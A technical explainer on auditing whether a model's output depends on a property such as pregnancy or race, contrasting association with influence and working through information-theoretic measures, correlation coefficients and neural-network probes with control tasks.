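# Association and influence: measuring whether a model's output depends on a given quantity

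## Why association and influence are measured separately

A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns an answer, such as which advertisement to show a customer or whether to grant a loan. To do this, it computes many intermediate quantities, such as sums, yes/no conditions and, in a neural network (a model that passes numbers through layers of simple units), the values at each layer. Auditors often want to know whether the answer depends on a particular property of the case, such as a person's age or religion or, for a model that answers questions, the truth of a statement. A model that never receives the property as an input may still compute something that stands in for it.

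Association is how much an observer can learn about one variable from another in a given population, whatever the cause of the relationship. Influence is how much the model's output changes when someone changes a quantity and holds fixed everything else that does not depend on it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) combines the two by defining "proxy use" of a property as a case where one of the model's intermediate quantities is both associated with the property and influential on the output.

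### The parts of the problem

X is the input, meaning everything the model receives about one case, and Y is the output. U is an intermediate quantity, meaning any value the model computes between X and Y. The simplest example of U is an input itself. Z is the target variable, the property that the model may or may not use. The cases come from a population, such as all the customers of a shop, and the population determines how often each combination of values occurs.

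Z is a property of the case and need not appear anywhere in the model. But the auditor needs to know Z for at least a sample of cases to compare it with U. Datta and colleagues point out that a shop's purchase database would rarely record pregnancy, so an auditor may first have to infer who is pregnant to find out whether the shop's model relies on it.

Two variables are associated if learning the value of one can change the probabilities of the other. Otherwise, they are independent. For yes/no variables, independence means that the probability that both are yes is the product of their separate probabilities. If 10% of customers are pregnant and 30% own a bicycle, the two are independent only if 3% of customers are pregnant and own a bicycle. Any higher or lower percentage means they are associated.

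Statisticians often measure the strength of an association using entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable before its value is known. A constant has zero entropy. A fair coin has more entropy than a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, because the second coin is easier to predict. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after another is known. It is zero when the second variable determines the first, and it equals the first variable's entropy when the two are independent.

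Conditional entropy depends on which of the two variables is conditioned on. Datta and colleagues give the example of a postcode whose final digit alone indicates race. The whole postcode then predicts race perfectly, but race predicts only the final digit of the postcode. Only the final digit is a full stand-in for race, because it and race predict each other.

The association between U and Z depends on the population. Suppose a model computes U from an applicant's postcode, and a lender starts using the model in a second city, where people of different races live on the same streets. The association between U and race drops, although the model has not changed.

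Influence is a property of the computation. *Probability, Random Variables, and Selectivity* (Dzhafarov and Kujala, 2013), a handbook chapter on which inputs affect which outputs, describes the test for a system that always returns the same output for the same inputs, which is to change one input, keep the others fixed, and see whether the output changes. The same test works for a quantity U in the middle of a model. The auditor replaces U with another value, the model recomputes every later step that depends on U, and everything else stays the same. Whether changing U can alter Y depends only on the model, but how often it does also depends on the population, because U may matter only for cases with some rare combination of other values.

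### Association without influence, and influence without association

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, describe a moving company whose hiring model receives inputs including each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Men in this population lift more, so gender, lifting ability and the hiring decision are all correlated. The model approves 20% of the women. To separate the effects of the two inputs, an analyst replaces one at a time with random values, which breaks the correlation between them. Randomizing every woman's recorded gender does not change the number of women approved, so gender is associated with the decision but does not influence it. Randomizing their lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%.

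The model may still be using gender by proxy, because lifting ability influences the decision and is associated with gender. But the finding does affect the company's defense, because an employer may be able to justify a lifting requirement as a business necessity, which is harder to do for a rule about gender.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same gap in real health data. They trained a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then divided the credit for each prediction among the features in two ways, both based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The first method measures how the expected prediction changes when an observer *learns*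 a feature's value, and the second measures how it changes when someone *sets* that value. Body mass index received no credit under the second method but did receive some under the first, because it is correlated with features in the model.

The reverse case, influence without association, can be shown without data. In a lottery for school places, the ticket number alone determines who gets in, and it is independent of the applicant's religion. An auditor who looked only for influential quantities would rank the ticket number first.

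Statistical dependence does not by itself establish influence, and Dzhafarov and Kujala give an example of how someone could mistakenly infer one from the other. A participant in an experiment sees a flash on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither, and reports on each side separately. The two reports are usually dependent. Someone might then reason that because the left report depends on the right report, and the right report depends on the right flash, the left report must depend on the right flash. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a participant who is more alert on some trials than on others could produce correlated reports even if each flash affected only the report on its own side.

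Researchers disagree about which of the two questions an explanation of a model should answer. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that crediting an output to its inputs is a causal problem, and that methods that condition on observed feature values instead of setting them rest on a misconception. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, reports the opposing view from work on risk management, that setting one feature without changing those correlated with it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data. It also notes that the two questions have the same answer only when the features are mutually independent, which is unusual.

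Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and their two experiments support this. The first used a model of loan defaults, where an applicant wants to know about this particular bank's model. They changed each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, starting with the feature given the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when credit was assigned by setting values than by learning them. The second used gene data and simulated a drug response from 40 causal genes out of 1,000. Here a biologist wants to know about the disease, and is willing to spread credit over genes that the model leaves out. The method based on learning values recovered more of the 40 from a sparse model, one that keeps only a few of the correlated genes.

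Whether a model's output depends on Z is a question about the model, which is a reason to measure influence. But a model that does not take Z as an input may have nothing labelled "Z" to change. The auditor then has to measure association to find out which of the influential quantities are related to Z.

### Four retailers

In 2012 the American department store Target drew criticism for using customers' shopping histories to predict which of them were pregnant and marketing baby items to them. Datta and colleagues build four small models around this case. Each chooses between an advertisement for baby products and some other advertisement. There are four equally likely purchases: prenatal vitamins, scent-free lotion, alcohol and camping gear. For simplicity, pregnant customers buy only the first two, and other customers buy only the last two.

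The first retailer reads pregnancy status from its own pharmacy's prescription data and shows the baby advertisement to pregnant customers. An auditor can detect this explicit use by experiment, because changing only the recorded status changes the advertisement.

The second model has no medical records. It shows the baby advertisement to buyers of vitamins or lotion and the other advertisement to buyers of alcohol or camping gear. The model has no "pregnancy" input to experiment on, but association can still be measured, because the advertisement that customers see matches their pregnancy status.

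The third retailer also looks only at purchases. It shows the baby advertisement to buyers of vitamins or alcohol, and the other advertisement to buyers of lotion or camping gear. Each advertisement reaches half of the pregnant customers and half of the other customers. The retailer could have inferred pregnancy from its data but did not, so it does not use pregnancy. An auditor who forbade every influential input that predicts pregnancy would wrongly condemn this retailer, along with most models that learn from data, because almost any property can be predicted from enough inputs.

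The fourth separates buyers of vitamins or lotion from the rest, as the second does, and then uses retail engagement, meaning whether the customer tends to view advertisements. Engagement is independent of pregnancy. Buyers of vitamins or lotion get the baby advertisement if they are highly engaged, and other customers get it if they are not, though those customers would not look at it anyway. If half of all customers are highly engaged, the baby advertisement goes to half the pregnant customers and half the rest, so its association with pregnancy vanishes. With any other share, some association remains. At 70%, for example, the advertisement would reach 70% of the pregnant customers and 30% of the others. Datta and colleagues call this masked proxy use, because the model still infers who is pregnant and uses the result to help decide what each customer sees.

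| Retailer | Is the advertisement associated with pregnancy? | Does changing the recorded pregnancy status change it? | Can changing the purchases change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Yes | Yes | Not an input |
| Use inferred from purchases | Yes | Not an input | Yes |
| No use | No | Not an input | Yes |
| Masked use | No | Not an input | Yes |

The last two rows are identical. Association between output and target finds the first two retailers but misses the fourth. Influence of the target as an input finds only the first. Influence of purchases finds the second and fourth but also wrongly flags the third. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same five authors, applies the four cases to a bank that decides on home loans, with race in place of pregnancy and postcodes in place of purchases. The pattern is the same.

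### What an auditor has to see

The tests in the table need only black-box access, which Datta, Sen and Zick define as complete control of the inputs and a full view of the outputs. Some auditors have less access and work only from records of past cases. An auditor with white-box access can also read the model's internals, such as the conditions in a decision tree, the weights in a linear model, or the values at each layer of a network. With white-box access to the fourth retailer's model, an auditor can test whether the condition "bought vitamins or lotion" is associated with pregnancy, then change the result of that condition alone to see whether the advertisement changes. This condition passes both tests. The corresponding condition in the third retailer's model, "bought vitamins or alcohol", is influential but independent of pregnancy.

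In an example this small, a black-box auditor could also tell the cases apart by looking at engaged and unengaged customers separately, because the association with pregnancy reappears within each group. But the auditor would have to guess that engagement is the variable to split on, which is much harder in a model with hundreds of inputs. Datta and colleagues claim only that telling the cases apart from outside is "non-trivial".

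Another example involves two programs that no black-box test can distinguish. Take two independent fair coins, A and Z. The first program simply returns A. The second uses XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. It computes A XOR Z, then XORs the result with Z again, which recovers A. The two programs therefore give the same output on every input. Inside the second, however, the copy of Z used in the last step matches the target, Z, perfectly, and changing that copy alone changes the output. By this standard the second program uses Z even though its output never varies with Z. This may seem odd, but any definition of use based on the steps of a computation will produce some results like it.

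### A running example

A smaller example, with numbers, will serve for the calculations in later sections. U and Z each take the values 0 and 1, with these probabilities:

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| U = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

U and Z are each 1 half the time, and they agree in 80% of cases. They are not independent, since independence would put 0.25 in every cell. U could be the condition "bought vitamins or lotion" in a more realistic shop, where some pregnant customers buy camping gear. A third variable, V, also takes the values 0 and 1 and is independent of both U and Z, as engagement was.

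The first model outputs U AND V, where V is 1 with probability 0.3. Changing U changes the output in only 30% of cases, because the output is always 0 when V is 0. The output is still somewhat associated with Z, because U is associated with Z.

The second model outputs U XOR V, where V is a fair coin. The output has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever the value of U, so it is independent of U and of Z. But switching U always switches the output if V is held fixed. Except for the labels on the two advertisements, this model is the same as the masked retailer with an imperfect predictor of pregnancy. The association between U and Z comes from the table, so it is the same in both models. Only the rest of the computation differs.

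The example gives its probabilities, but an auditor has to estimate them from a finite set of cases. A model fitted to training data reflects some patterns that hold in those cases only by luck. An auditor who searches thousands of intermediate quantities for one that matches Z will also find a few that match by luck. Such matches will usually disappear in held-out data, meaning cases used neither to train the model nor to choose which quantities to test. Datta and colleagues therefore assume a dataset in two parts, one for training the model and one for validation, and the validation part must include the value of the target variable for each case.

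## Measures of association between two variables

An auditor can use several measures of how strongly an intermediate quantity U is associated with a target variable Z. They give different values for the same data, and some are zero for certain perfectly regular relationships. The probabilities in the running example are known, so each measure can be calculated from them.

### Mutual information

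The entropy of a variable, written H, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value, and is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. The joint entropy H(U,Z) is the same sum over every combination of values of U and Z, here the four cells of the table.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about Z that comes from learning U:

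I(U;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|U)

The uncertainty about the pair equals the uncertainty about U plus whatever remains about Z once U is known, so H(U,Z) = H(U) + H(Z|U). Substituting this into the definition gives

I(U;Z) = H(U) + H(Z) − H(U,Z)

The mutual information between two variables U and Z is symmetric, so U is exactly as informative about Z as Z is about U. It is zero when the two are independent and positive otherwise.

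In the running example, U and Z each have an entropy of 1 bit. The two cells with probability 0.4 add 0.529 bits each to the joint entropy, and the two with probability 0.1 add 0.332 bits each. The joint entropy is therefore 1.722 bits, and the mutual information is 2 − 1.722 = 0.278 bits.

The best way to predict Z from U is to guess that they are equal, which gives an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.50 without U. Accuracy is easier to understand than bits, but it can hide an association when Z is rare. Suppose 10% of customers are pregnant, and the rate is 30% among the fifth of customers who buy a certain lotion and 5% among the rest. The best guess for every customer is "not pregnant", which is right 90% of the time with or without the lotion data. The mutual information, however, is positive, at 0.064 bits.

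### The normalized form

Mutual information has no fixed maximum, because variables with more possible values can share more bits. Datta and colleagues wanted a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect proxy. They call U a perfect proxy for Z if some function turns U into Z and another function turns Z back into U, without error in either direction. To measure how far a real quantity falls short of this, they add up the uncertainty that remains in each direction, H(U|Z) + H(Z|U), and divide by the joint entropy:

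association = 1 − (H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)) / H(U,Z)

This is the same as mutual information divided by joint entropy. To see why, put everything over the common denominator, which makes the numerator

H(U,Z) − H(U|Z) − H(Z|U)

Since H(U,Z) = H(Z) + H(U|Z), the difference H(U,Z) − H(U|Z) equals H(Z). Subtracting H(Z|U) leaves H(Z) − H(Z|U), which is the definition of the mutual information I(U;Z). So the association is I(U;Z) / H(U,Z).

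In the running example, each conditional entropy is 0.722 bits, so the association is 1 − 1.444/1.722 = 0.16. Dividing 0.278 by 1.722 gives the same value.

Other papers use the name "normalized mutual information" for ratios with different denominators, and two normalized figures are comparable only if their denominators are the same. *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* (2011), a paper on comparing ways of grouping a network's members, lists five quantities that mutual information can never exceed and that could serve as the denominator: the smaller of the two entropies, their geometric mean, their ordinary mean, the larger of the two, and the joint entropy. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) counts at least six proposals and uses the ordinary mean. In the running example, the first four denominators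 all equal 1 bit, so an auditor using any of them would report 0.28 where Datta and colleagues would report 0.16.

### Renaming, and prediction in both directions

Datta and colleagues chose their measure to meet two requirements. One is that renaming values should not change the result. If U is 0 whenever Z is 1, and 1 whenever Z is 0, then U determines Z, but a test that only checked whether U equals Z would miss the association. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the values, not their labels, so any measure made from entropies meets this requirement.

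The other requirement is that U and Z should predict each other. In the earlier postcode example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common postcodes, half ending in 0 and half in 1, and the final digit exactly matches an evenly split race variable. The final digit then has an association of 1 with race. The full postcode has an entropy of 9.97 bits, of which race accounts for one, so its association with race is 1/9.97, or 0.10. The measure therefore gives a low score to an input that determines race but also contains much other information.

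The requirement should also clear the third retailer, because pregnancy does not predict which of two products a customer bought. The strict definition of a perfect proxy does clear it, but the graded version, which uses the normalized measure, may not. The purchase has four equally likely values and so 2 bits of entropy, one of which it shares with pregnancy, giving an association of 0.5. If the auditor counts the purchase itself as an intermediate quantity, any association threshold of 0.5 or below will flag the retailer.

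A drawback of the two-way requirement is that one-way predictors can go undetected. Suppose a lender's model turns each postcode into a neighborhood score with 1,000 distinct values, and the scores for one race are all higher than the scores for the other. Anyone who knows the score knows the applicant's race, yet the association is again only 0.10. If the model then compares the score with a cutoff that separates the two races, the result of the comparison is an intermediate quantity with an association of 1, which the auditor will find. But if the model simply adds the score to a total, there may be no such quantity.

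### The ceiling on the normalized measure

The normalized measure often cannot reach 1 even in principle. Two variables cannot share more information than the less uncertain one contains, so I(U;Z) is at most the smaller of H(U) and H(Z). The pair is at least as uncertain as either variable alone, so H(U,Z) is at least the larger of the two. Dividing the most that the numerator can be by the least that the denominator can be gives

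I(U;Z) / H(U,Z) ≤ min(H(U), H(Z)) / max(H(U), H(Z))

The association equals this ceiling exactly when the variable with more entropy determines the other. The associations for the full postcode (1/9.97) and the four-valued purchase (1/2) both equal their ceilings.

When a condition is rare, the maximum possible association is very low. A yes/no quantity that is true in 1% of cases has an entropy of 0.081 bits, while an evenly split Z has 1 bit, so the association between them cannot exceed about 0.08.

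If Z is also yes/no, the maximum is lower still. Reaching 0.08 would require Z to determine U, but a variable that splits the population in half cannot pick out 1% of it. U comes closest when it is true only if Z is 1. Suppose half of a shop's customers are pregnant, and 1% of all customers buy a brand of vitamin that only pregnant women buy. The mutual information between buying it and being pregnant is then 0.010 bits, and the association is 0.009. Datta and colleagues describe proxy use in one of their experiments, with an association of 0.1 and an influence of 0.1, as relatively strong. Buying the vitamin has less than a tenth of that association with pregnancy, even though every customer who buys it is pregnant.

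Choosing another denominator helps only partly. Dividing by the smaller entropy raises the vitamin's score from 0.009 to 0.12, but it also gives the full postcode and the third retailer's purchases a score of 1, because it removes the two-way requirement's penalty for extra detail. Dividing by H(Z), which gives the share of the uncertainty about Z that U removes, leaves the vitamin's score at 0.01. Any average over the whole population will give little weight to a condition that only 1% of it meets. An auditor worried about rare conditions has to measure directly how common Z is among the cases where U is true.

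### Squared correlation

The covariance of two numerical variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Dividing it by the square root of the product of their variances gives the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, square this number, so that a strong negative relationship counts as much as a strong positive one:

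association = Cov(U,Z)² / (Var(U) × Var(Z))

In the running example, the average of U × Z is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Each variance is 0.25, so the squared correlation is 0.0225/0.0625 = 0.36, more than twice the normalized mutual information from the same table.

Yeom and colleagues also describe squared correlation geometrically. If we treat variables as arrows and covariance as their dot product, squared correlation is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when the arrows lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. This makes it practical to search the weighted sums inside a linear model for one that lies nearly along the same line as Z.

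Squared correlation measures only how closely a relationship follows a straight line. Suppose a health insurer's model records blood pressure as −1 (low), 0 (normal) or 1 (high), all equally common, and patients have a certain illness exactly when their pressure is abnormal. Blood pressure then determines illness, but the correlation between them is zero because the high and low readings cancel out. If the categories are renumbered so that low is 1, normal is 0 and high is 2, the squared correlation becomes 0.75. Squared correlation therefore fails the renaming requirement, except when both variables have only two values.

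Yeom and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a linear model uses only linear relationships. Their algebra partly supports this. They show that when Z is yes/no, squared correlation is proportional to the squared difference between the two groups' averages, so a correlation of zero means that the groups have the same average. In the blood pressure example, if a linear model adds the reading to a risk score, the reading contributes the same amount on average for sick and healthy patients. But the insurer may then apply a cutoff to the score. If it refuses everyone whose reading is 1, it refuses half of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones.

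Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank before computing the correlation, so it can measure curved relationships as long as they always rise or always fall. It is also zero for blood pressure and illness.

### Measures that detect any kind of dependence

Statisticians have proposed many coefficients that are zero only when two variables are independent. Three of them differ in ways that matter for an audit.

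**Distance correlation** comes from *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007). The analyst computes the distance between every pair of cases on U, then does the same on Z, which gives two tables of distances. The analyst centers each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average, then multiplies the tables entry by entry and averages the products. This average is large if cases that are unusually far apart on U are also unusually far apart on Z. Rescaling puts it between 0 and 1.

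Distance correlation is symmetric, and it works when U or Z is a list of numbers, since distances can be measured between lists. Székely and colleagues prove that, if the variables have finite averages, it is zero only if they are independent. They also prove that in a sample it can equal 1 only if one variable is a shifted, rescaled and possibly rotated or reflected copy of the other, so a perfect but curved relationship scores below 1. The distance correlation between blood pressure and illness is 0.56.

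**The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion** (HSIC) replaces distances with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (De Lozzo and Marrel, 2014) presents the two measures side by side, and their formulas have the same form. HSIC is symmetric and, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the two variables are independent. It can be used with any objects for which someone can define a similarity score.

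HSIC has no fixed upper limit such as 1, and its size depends on the kernel. De Lozzo and Marrel use a Gaussian kernel. The analyst chooses the kernel's width, which sets how quickly similarity falls off with squared distance. De Lozzo and Marrel base the width on the variance of the data, which gives an HSIC of 0.087 for the running example. Setting the squared width to 1 instead gives 0.036 for the same table. It is therefore hard to judge the strength of an association from a single HSIC value, but HSIC can still show that an association exists or rank several quantities under the same kernel.

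**Chatterjee's coefficient** is deliberately one-way. Chatterjee (2019), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, sorts the cases by U and then looks at how much the rank of Z jumps from each case to the next. If Z is a function of U, cases with similar U will usually have similar Z, and the jumps will be small. With n cases and no ties, the coefficient is

1 − 3 × (sum of the absolute jumps in rank) / (n² − 1)

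As the sample grows, this coefficient approaches a number that is 0 only if U and Z are independent and 1 only if Z is a function of U. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) calls it a measure of complete dependence, as opposed to a measure of whether one variable rises with another. The coefficient can be 1 even when U is far from being a function of Z. For blood pressure and illness, it is 1 from pressure to illness and 0.25 from illness to pressure. Taking the larger of the two values gives a symmetric version.

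Chatterjee tried the coefficient on Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of sweet peas, which include 700 pairs of average pea diameters, one for a mother plant and one for its daughter. The Pearson correlation between the two diameters is about 0.35, and their normalized mutual information, computed from the counts of each pair of values, is about 0.53. Chatterjee's coefficient is about 0.11 from mother to daughter but about 0.92 from daughter to mother, so the daughter's diameter almost determines the mother's. For example, mothers with a diameter of 15 had daughters at 13.77, 14.77 and 16.77, among other values, but all 46 daughters recorded at 13.77 had mothers at 15. Chatterjee attributes the pattern to some quirk in the data collection or recording.

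An auditor could find the same pattern in a customer database if the last digits of an account number depended on the branch where the customer signed up. Correlation would give little sign of it. By contrast, tests using Chatterjee's coefficient are poor at detecting weak associations that are linear or always rise or fall, according to *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (Chatterjee, 2022). The older coefficients are better for those. *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) examines what a single coefficient of this kind leaves unexplained about the shape of a relationship.

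| Measure | Zero only if independent? | Symmetric? | Running example | Blood pressure (U) and illness (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes | 0.278 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Normalized by joint entropy | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Best accuracy in predicting Z from U | Does not apply | No | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Squared correlation | No | Yes | 0.36 | 0 |
| Distance correlation | Yes | Yes | 0.60 | 0.56 |
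| HSIC, width set from the variance | Yes | Yes | 0.087 | 0.10 |
| Chatterjee's coefficient, U to Z | Yes | No | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Chatterjee's coefficient, Z to U | Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.25 |

For two yes/no variables, the newer coefficients add nothing to ordinary correlation, because distance correlation equals its absolute value and Chatterjee's coefficient equals its square in both directions. The choice of measure starts to matter when U has three or more values, as when U is a sum in a linear model or the value at a unit in a neural network. A one-way measure from U to Z is right for an auditor who wants to know whether U reveals Z. The normalized measure is better for checking whether U also contains little information besides Z.

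### Association given a third variable

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether U is associated with Z beyond what some third variable W already explains. Conditional mutual information measures this. It is the drop in uncertainty about Z from learning U when W is already known:

I(U;Z|W) = H(Z|W) − H(Z|U,W)

The auditor computes the mutual information between U and Z separately for the cases with each value of W, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is. The average is zero when U and Z are independent within every group.

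Suppose half of the applicants to the moving company from earlier are men, and that 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift heavy loads. The hiring model uses U, which records whether an applicant has worked in a warehouse. Among applicants who can lift heavy loads, 90% have worked in a warehouse, compared with 10% of those who cannot. These rates are the same for men and women. U and gender share 0.173 bits of information, but they share none given lifting ability, so warehouse experience adds no information about gender once lifting ability is known.

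Conditioning can also reveal an association, as with the masked retailer. The output of the U XOR V model shares no information with Z overall, but among cases with the same value of V, the output always equals U or always equals its opposite, so it shares the full 0.278 bits with Z.

Calculating mutual information requires an estimate of the probability of each combination of values, which is difficult to get when the variables are continuous. Azadkia and Chatterjee extended the one-way coefficient for continuous variables to include a third variable, W. *On Azadkia-Chatterjee's conditional dependence coefficient* (2021) explains that the extended coefficient is zero only if the two variables are independent given W. Chatterjee adds that it is 1 only if one variable is a function of the other given W, and that it is undefined if W alone determines the variable to be predicted.

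Conditional association is the right measure once someone has decided that using W is acceptable. For example, an employer that has shown lifting ability to be a business necessity can reasonably ask whether the rest of its model is associated with gender. Yeom and colleagues allow the same kind of justification in linear models by letting the auditor exempt one input. But if nobody has justified using W, conditioning on it can hide the association the auditor is looking for. Suppose a lender's model contains two copies of the same neighborhood score, and the score predicts race. Given either copy, the other has no association with race, so an auditor who tested each copy conditional on the other would clear both.

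## Measuring association in neural networks with trained predictors

The measures in the previous section work well when U is a single number or has a few possible values, but a layer of a neural network produces a vector, a long list of activations. For example, each layer of OLMo 3 32B, the language model studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), outputs 5,120 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). To measure how strongly such a vector is associated with a target variable Z, researchers usually train a small predictor, called a probe, to predict Z from the vector.

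### From tables to probes

An auditor who calculates mutual information from a table needs several cases in each cell. Even if the auditor rounds each of the 5,120 numbers to 0 or 1, the table has 2^5120 rows, and nearly every case will have a row to itself. When every case has its own row, U appears to determine Z, so the estimate of H(Z|U) is zero and the estimated mutual information equals H(Z), even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

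Testing one activation at a time avoids this problem but misses information that appears only when several activations are combined. Suppose one unit outputs a large random number and another outputs the same number plus Z. Subtracting the first from the second gives Z exactly, but either unit alone reveals almost nothing about Z. Distance correlation accepts whole vectors, but thousands of irrelevant activations can dominate the distances. The normalized measure will be close to zero because the vector contains so much other information, as with the full postcode.

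To use a probe, the auditor first runs the network on labeled inputs, such as true and false statements, and stores the activations at one layer with the value of Z for each input. The auditor then fits the probe on some of these cases, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and scores it on held-out cases. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability for each value of Z. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.

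### What the score means

Accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the probe gets right, is the most common score. Cross-entropy also takes the probe's confidence into account. It is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct value of Z.

Subtracting the held-out cross-entropy from H(Z) gives, in expectation, a lower bound on the mutual information between U and Z. To see why, let p be the true probability of a value of Z given the activations, and q the probe's estimate. The cross-entropy exceeds H(Z|U) by the average of log₂(p/q). The logarithm curve bends downward, so the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. That average, which weights each value of Z by p, is the sum of the q's, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The average of log₂(p/q) is therefore never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Z|U),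 and

H(Z) − cross-entropy ≤ H(Z) − H(Z|U) = I(U;Z)

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives the same inequality in terms of the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

In the running example, where U and Z agree in 80% of cases, three probes could all guess that Z equals U but with different confidence:

| Probability the probe gives to its guess | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on mutual information (bits) |
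|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.340 | −0.340 |

All three probes have the same accuracy. The first gives the correct probabilities, so its bound equals the true mutual information. The other two are overconfident, and the last one's bound is useless.

The bound holds only for cases that the probe did not see in training. A probe that has memorized its training labels has a cross-entropy of zero on them, even if the activations are independent of Z. Even on held-out cases, the score can exceed the true mutual information by chance, so an auditor also needs a confidence interval.

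A layer that computes its activations from the input alone cannot, as a whole, contain more information about Z than the input does. (The vector at a single word can gain information, because language models move information between words.) A high probe score therefore does not mean that the network has created information about Z. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) compares a message with its encrypted version. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out either from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything the message is about. But almost any real predictor will be more accurate when given the plain text.

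A probe therefore measures how accessible the information is to a certain kind of predictor, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a model's training data, notes that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

### Control tasks

A high score can also mislead. If a layer preserves all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to compute almost anything from it, so the probe may be computing a quantity that the network never computed.

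Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

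| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is no better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorizing random tags. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not help. The large probe's selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

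Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the higher accuracy on the first layer may come from word identity, which is easier to recover there and helps the probe guess the part of speech.

An auditor must attach the random labels to something that recurs in the held-out data, such as words. If the auditor instead shuffles labels separately for each case, no probe can predict them on held-out cases, however powerful it is. This shuffling can reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as test cases leaking into the training set, but not whether the probe is too powerful.

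Later papers questioned whether control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe simply memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran a control task on a network with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. If the control score reflected only the probe, it should not have depended on the network. Selectivity is therefore better understood as a comparison of how easily a probe learns two tasks from the same activations. Control tasks are still recommended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, advises researchers to report them and to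 use the simplest probe that works.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure both how well a probe eventually does and how much effort it takes to learn the task. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take to send. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe in some way.

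With the online code, the sender pays by teaching. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until no labels are left. The total is

description length = t₁ × log₂ K + Σ log₂(1/q)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and q is the probability that the latest probe gave to each later label before seeing it.

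For example, take 1,000 evenly split yes/no labels. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on those 100 can encode the rest at 0.1 bits each, the total is 190 bits. If the next 400 labels instead take 0.9 bits each and only the last 500 take 0.1, the total is 510 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second one took more data to train.

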